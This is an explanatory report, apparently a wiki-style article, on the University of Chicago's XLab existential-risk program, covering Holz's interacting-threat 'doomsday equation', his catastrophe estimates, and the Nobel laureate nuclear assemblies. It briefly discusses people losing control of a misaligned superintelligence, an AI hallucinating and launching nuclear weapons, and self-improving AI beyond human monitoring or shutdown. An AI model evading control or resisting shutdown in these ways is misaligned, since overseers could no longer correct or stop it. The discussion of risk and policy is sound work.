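Holz also said that one student had gone on to play "a major role" in passing New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. If true, this would be one of the clearest examples of XLab's influence. He did not name the student or describe their work, and no other source has confirmed the claim. Many people usually work on a bill like this, so one person's contribution would be hard to judge even if the student were named.

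### From one course to a degree

XLab's plans for a formal program of study have become more ambitious. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute said that XLab eventually aimed to offer a minor. In early 2026 Holz said that *Are We Doomed?* might grow into a minor or a major, and by June he was planning a degree program. He told Physics Today that his ultimate goal was "to create a new discipline" that deals with existential threats as a whole.

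The courses available to students have changed much less. *Are We Doomed?* is still the only undergraduate class that Physics Today mentions. A minor would need more courses and, under the 2023 plan, active faculty research groups. XLab could perhaps draw on related classes that other Chicago professors have taught, such as Michael Rossi's on ancient medicine or Fred Ciesla's on Earth as a planet, but there is no sign that it has done so.

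Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience in 2025, with about 30 students from 14 countries, and plans to admit its first PhD students in fall 2027. XLab has not announced a date for its own degree.

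## Where do XLab's leaders want to take it, and how central is AI?

Holz wants existential risk to become its own discipline because he thinks people misjudge the threats when they study them one at a time. In his view, much of the danger comes from how the threats affect each other. "When you worry about the risks of AI," he told Physics Today, "it's generally AI plus something else". He mentioned AI combined with nuclear command and control, infrastructure, cyberattacks and disinformation.

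Holz told Shapira that the field has no journal, no major and no real research community. He would like every high school and college graduate in the world to learn something about the field. He also thinks physicists have a moral responsibility to deal with dangers that come from science. His motive was partly personal. He told Galchen that after a run of discoveries about black holes and neutron stars, he "fell into a postpartum depression of sorts" and wanted to do something that felt relevant.

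### Why study the threats together?

Holz doubts that it is worth spending much time deciding which threat to blame for a catastrophe. He asked Shapira whether AI or nuclear weapons would be to blame if an AI system that controlled a country's nuclear weapons hallucinated something and launched them. In another of his examples, climate change drives tens or hundreds of millions of people from their homes, countries fight over water and farmland, and one of the wars turns nuclear. He would rather compare a world with climate change to one without it and ask how much more likely catastrophe is in the first.

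This is a sensible way to measure a threat's importance, but the shares can add up to more than 100 percent. If a war required both the faulty AI and the weapons, removing either one would have prevented it, so each accounts for the whole disaster. Almost any threat multiplier can look important on this measure. To decide what to work on, a lab would also need to know which causes it could reduce.

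S. M. Amadae, who directs Cambridge's center, gave Physics Today a different reason for studying threats together. A volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter could all cause food shortages, so the same preparations would help with all three. Her argument is easier to act on than Holz's because governments can stockpile food without knowing how the threats interact.

### The doomsday equation

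In early 2026, Holz was still working on what he calls a "doomsday equation", an attempt to describe mathematically how threats interact. The Bulletin's board sets the Doomsday Clock by discussion and consensus, with no calculation. Holz lists the threats, gives each a prior (a starting probability based on what he already knows) and adds terms for how they affect one another. He said that each threat taken alone gives a reasonable-sounding number, but with even "very mild couplings, things change radically".

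An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 2 percent, and four other problems could each double it. Each problem has a 50 percent chance of occurring, independently of the others. On average, each one multiplies the risk by 1.5, so the expected risk is 2% × 1.5⁴, or about 10 percent, though the actual risk depends on how many of the problems occur.

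| Problems that occur | Chance of this | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 2% |
| 1 | 25% | 4% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 8% |
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 32% |

The result depends on multipliers that nobody has measured, and doubling a risk is not especially mild. If each problem raised the risk by only a fifth, the expected risk would be about 3 percent, and if each tripled it, 32 percent. The result also assumes that the four problems occur independently. If they always occurred together or not at all, doubling would give 17 percent instead of 10.

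An expert who puts the chance of nuclear war at 2 percent has probably already allowed for AI and climate change, so multiplying by them again would count them twice and exaggerate the risk. Some interactions may also reduce risk, for instance if AI speeds up vaccine development.

Civilization has not ended before, so Holz has no statistics to work from, and he told Shapira that the priors play a major role. For now the equation is probably more useful for finding where people disagree than for calculating a total. Anyone who thinks climate change makes nuclear war much more likely would have to state how much more likely and defend the number.

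### How likely does Holz think catastrophe is?

Holz gave Shapira a rough estimate of the probability that civilization will end, from any cause, within about a century. His distribution peaks at 30 to 40 percent, perhaps 50. He would be shocked if the true figure were below 20 percent, but he doesn't think it is 99 percent. He pictures the end of civilization as a world without electricity, cell phones or functioning governments.

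Shapira asked Holz how likely it was that people would lose control of a misaligned superintelligence by 2050. Shapira's estimate was about 50 percent. Holz said 10 to 20 percent, with big uncertainties, and was open to the possibility that it should be much higher. He made no firm claim about what would follow if nobody could turn such a system off. Later in the interview, Shapira described the 10 to 20 percent as the chance of misaligned AI killing everyone. Holz didn't correct him, though this was a stronger claim than Holz had made.

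The two estimates cover different periods and different outcomes, so it isn't possible to work out from them how much of Holz's total comes from AI. They are also his own, not XLab's or the Bulletin's.

Holz would welcome a pause in AI development, which he thinks would probably be better for the world. But he is not sure it is "the place to put all our chips", given how much money companies are investing and how badly the major powers get along. He compared a pause to abolishing nuclear weapons, which many people want but which seems unlikely to be achievable within a year. In the meantime he wants regulation and major investment in AI safety. He also agreed with Shapira that governments should prepare for a pause in case they decide they need one.

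The politics may have shifted a little since then. According to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026), more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned in July that they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control its pace.

### Does AI belong in a class of its own?

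On January 27, 2026, the Bulletin moved the Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Shapira objected that the accompanying statement neglected misalignment. It covered AI as an aid to disinformation and a threat multiplier, but gave no indication that the board's chair put the chance of losing control at 10 to 20 percent. Shapira also cited a 2024 remark by Bronson, who then led the Bulletin, that "we're not yet convinced that it's existential".

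Holz conceded that the statement may not list misalignment explicitly, but said the board discusses it and that it is one of the reasons the statement calls AI a growing concern. He expected the Bulletin to become more specific over time. He also said the board has to express everything in a single number and mostly judges what has changed over the past year.

Shapira thinks AI is "in a league of its own" because superintelligence may be only a few years away, nobody knows how to control it, and there would be no second chance. Shapira thinks the world has a decent chance of getting through each year with nuclear weapons, with perhaps a 1 percent risk of failure.

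Holz disagreed sharply about nuclear weapons. He said that the world was lucky to get through the Cold War, with chances that were probably worse than even, and that the United States, Russia and China are now heading for a three-way arms race in which they can't each match the other two combined. He considers the nuclear danger "much more present" than the danger from AI, whose timing is very uncertain. He said the board treats the threats equally in the clock statement "because they're all equally a concern".

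Shapira's figure of 1 percent a year is in line with several estimates listed in *Nuclear weapons*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) put the yearly chance of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people at 0.54 percent. A 2005 survey of experts gave 2.21 percent a year for a nuclear attack. Even 1 percent a year adds up to about 21 percent by 2050 and 63 percent over a century. Muddling through may work for a few decades, but it is a poor plan for the century Holz has in mind. His case would be stronger if the estimates were about the end of civilization, since a single weapon could kill 1,000 people without endangering it.

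The disagreement also depends on what counts as the worst outcome. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) argues that nuclear war is a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. In Shapira's AI scenario, nobody survives. Under Holz's standard both would end civilization, so it makes sense to compare how likely they are. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than collapse, because nobody could recover from it, would give AI more weight even if the two were equally likely.

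### Evans and the skeptics

Evans has given no known public estimate of the risk from AI. His statements on AI are mostly about knowledge and science. The UChicago News podcast episode *Are we making AI too human?* introduces him as both a sociologist and a Google researcher. In it, he said the ability to "simulate collective outcomes" was improving dramatically. He was trying to build an AI "anthropologist" to sit in on his lab's meetings, interview people and perhaps suggest who should work together.

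Evans does worry about who controls the technology. In *How should social science think about AI?*, Farrell (2026) describes a New York Times piece he wrote with Evans and Alison Gopnik on the growing role of AI companies in shaping academic research. This matters for XLab because some of the results Second Look checks come from AI companies' research on their own models.

Holz asks whether AI could end civilization, while Evans mostly asks how it changes the way people think and make discoveries. This difference in emphasis doesn't mean that Evans considers extinction unlikely.

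Other Chicago academics are skeptical. In ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026), Hank Hoffmann, who chairs the university's computer science department, said he didn't think AI "by itself" was a threat to humanity at this point. Dan Linna, who directs law and technology initiatives at Northwestern University, said most experts believe that AI capable of threatening humanity is "many breakthroughs away".

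Hoffmann's view is closer to Holz's than the headline suggests. He worries about people using AI to attack power grids and financial networks, which is the kind of combination Holz talks about. He also sees advantages in a slowdown, because AI can already write software faster than people can verify it. Linna stressed a pause would delay other breakthroughs. Hoffmann and Holz could both be right, since Hoffmann was talking about the present and Holz about the period to 2050. Linna's claim is harder to reconcile with the developers' warning, six weeks earlier, that they might soon automate AI research.

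### The nuclear program

XLab's largest known nuclear project is the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War. It met on campus from July 14 to 16, 2025, ending on the 80th anniversary of the first nuclear test. XLab organized the meeting with the Bulletin, a group of laureates and the Pugwash Conferences, an international organization of scientists that works on disarmament. The university neither organized nor sponsored the meeting, according to the Nobel Laureate Assembly's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

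Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* (2025) credits the idea to Holz and the Nobel Prize–winning physicists David Gross and Brian Schmidt. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) credits only Gross and Schmidt. Both laureates thought the public had become complacent about nuclear war.

About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in closed sessions for two and a half days. Holz told the University of Chicago Magazine, in *Life itself*, that nuclear experts can be "a little bit insular" and that a laureate is not afraid to tell them when something makes no sense. It was unclear until the very end whether the group would agree on anything. When it did, 13 laureates and 40 experts issued the declaration, UChicago News reported. In the end 129 laureates signed it, more than 100 of whom had not been at the meeting.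 The laureates' names bring it attention and respect, but most of them are not experts on nuclear policy.

The main recommendations of the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) were:

- All countries should keep their moratorium on nuclear test explosions and bring the test ban treaty into force.
- Russia and the United States should negotiate a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, and China should discuss its growing arsenal.
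- Nuclear-armed countries should keep humans in control of their weapons, allow more time for decisions and involve at least two people in any decision to use them.
- China, Russia and the United States should give up massive investments in missile defense.
- Governments should pay for more research on the effects of nuclear war.

AI came up in only one of the nine paragraphs of recommendations, mainly as a reason for keeping humans in control.

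Holz said in early 2026 that the organizers had presented the recommendations at the United Nations and would do so again. But New START expired that February without a successor, so one of the most urgent recommendations had already failed. A declaration cannot force governments to negotiate, so the organizers are not to blame for that. Holz himself had set a modest standard, saying that if countries simply refrained from testing, "that would be a win". XLab can work directly on the research recommendation, as its students do in their project on nuclear winter.

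A second assembly met in July 2026 at the pope's summer residence near Rome, this time to discuss both AI and nuclear war. Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) lists the Chicago assembly and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War as the meeting's initiators. The more than 200 participants included experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. XLab's role is unconfirmed, but Holz spoke at the closing press conference, where he called AI "a technology we do not understand".

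AI was much more prominent this time. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems. It also called on governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI possible, and said nobody should let AI systems improve themselves without human involvement unless people could monitor and, if necessary, stop them.

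XLab wants to organize more such meetings. In 2026 the University of Chicago advertised for an *XLab Nuclear Program Lead* to direct the lab's nuclear research, events, publications and teaching, at a salary of $72,000 to $83,500 a year. The duties include running "successor efforts" to the 2025 assembly and seeking funding. The post requires two to five years of relevant experience, which is not much for someone who will represent XLab among nuclear experts.

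### What moved XLab toward AI and nuclear risk?

XLab's 2026 summer fellowship covered only AI, nuclear security and their overlap. The nuclear focus most likely comes from Holz, who chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock and told University of Chicago Magazine that nuclear war is "a much more dramatic threat than anything else". He also told Shapira that "AI has always been part of what we're about", noting that Hinton had lectured to his class and XLab had brought Stuart Russell to campus.

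But Holz's views do not explain why the fellowship dropped pandemics. He considers biological threats a problem on the same level as AI. He said the Bulletin's biology experts give the board its most terrifying presentation every year. Their latest concern is mirror life, synthetic organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural ones. Such organisms might have no predators and could spread without limit. If XLab had followed its founder's opinions, it would probably have kept biology. His argument that the threats interact is also a reason to study more of them.

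Students pushed for AI. They helped start the AI safety group, and Second Look grew out of Roe's idea. Holz says there is "a real hunger" for the subject of existential risk and that XLab can't keep up. But he told Physics Today that XLab's students don't like being told to pick a single threat. A lab with AI programs will also attract people who already care about AI, so XLab's students are not typical of the university.

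Donor influence is the explanation that best fits the timing, since the fellowship narrowed the year after Open Philanthropy's grant for work on transformative AI. But the published funding for 2026 was general support, which XLab could have spent on pandemics. Donors can influence a lab without setting conditions, because its leaders know what is likely to win the next grant. It is equally possible that XLab had already decided to concentrate on AI and applied for grants that suited its plans.

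The nuclear program may have separate backers. The Nobel Laureate Assembly's website displays the logo of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which has long supported work on nuclear security, and Pugwash lists the Outrider Foundation among the assembly's hosts. Neither foundation has a published grant to XLab for the event.

Most plausibly, donors helped make AI a large part of the fellowship, students shaped much of the AI work, and Holz built the nuclear program. It is harder to explain why the fellowship no longer covers biology, since both Holz and the fellowship's first donor took it seriously. XLab may have had too few people to supervise so many subjects. Its 2025 grant proposals would help settle the question by showing whether XLab planned the narrower fellowship before or after it saw what donors wanted.
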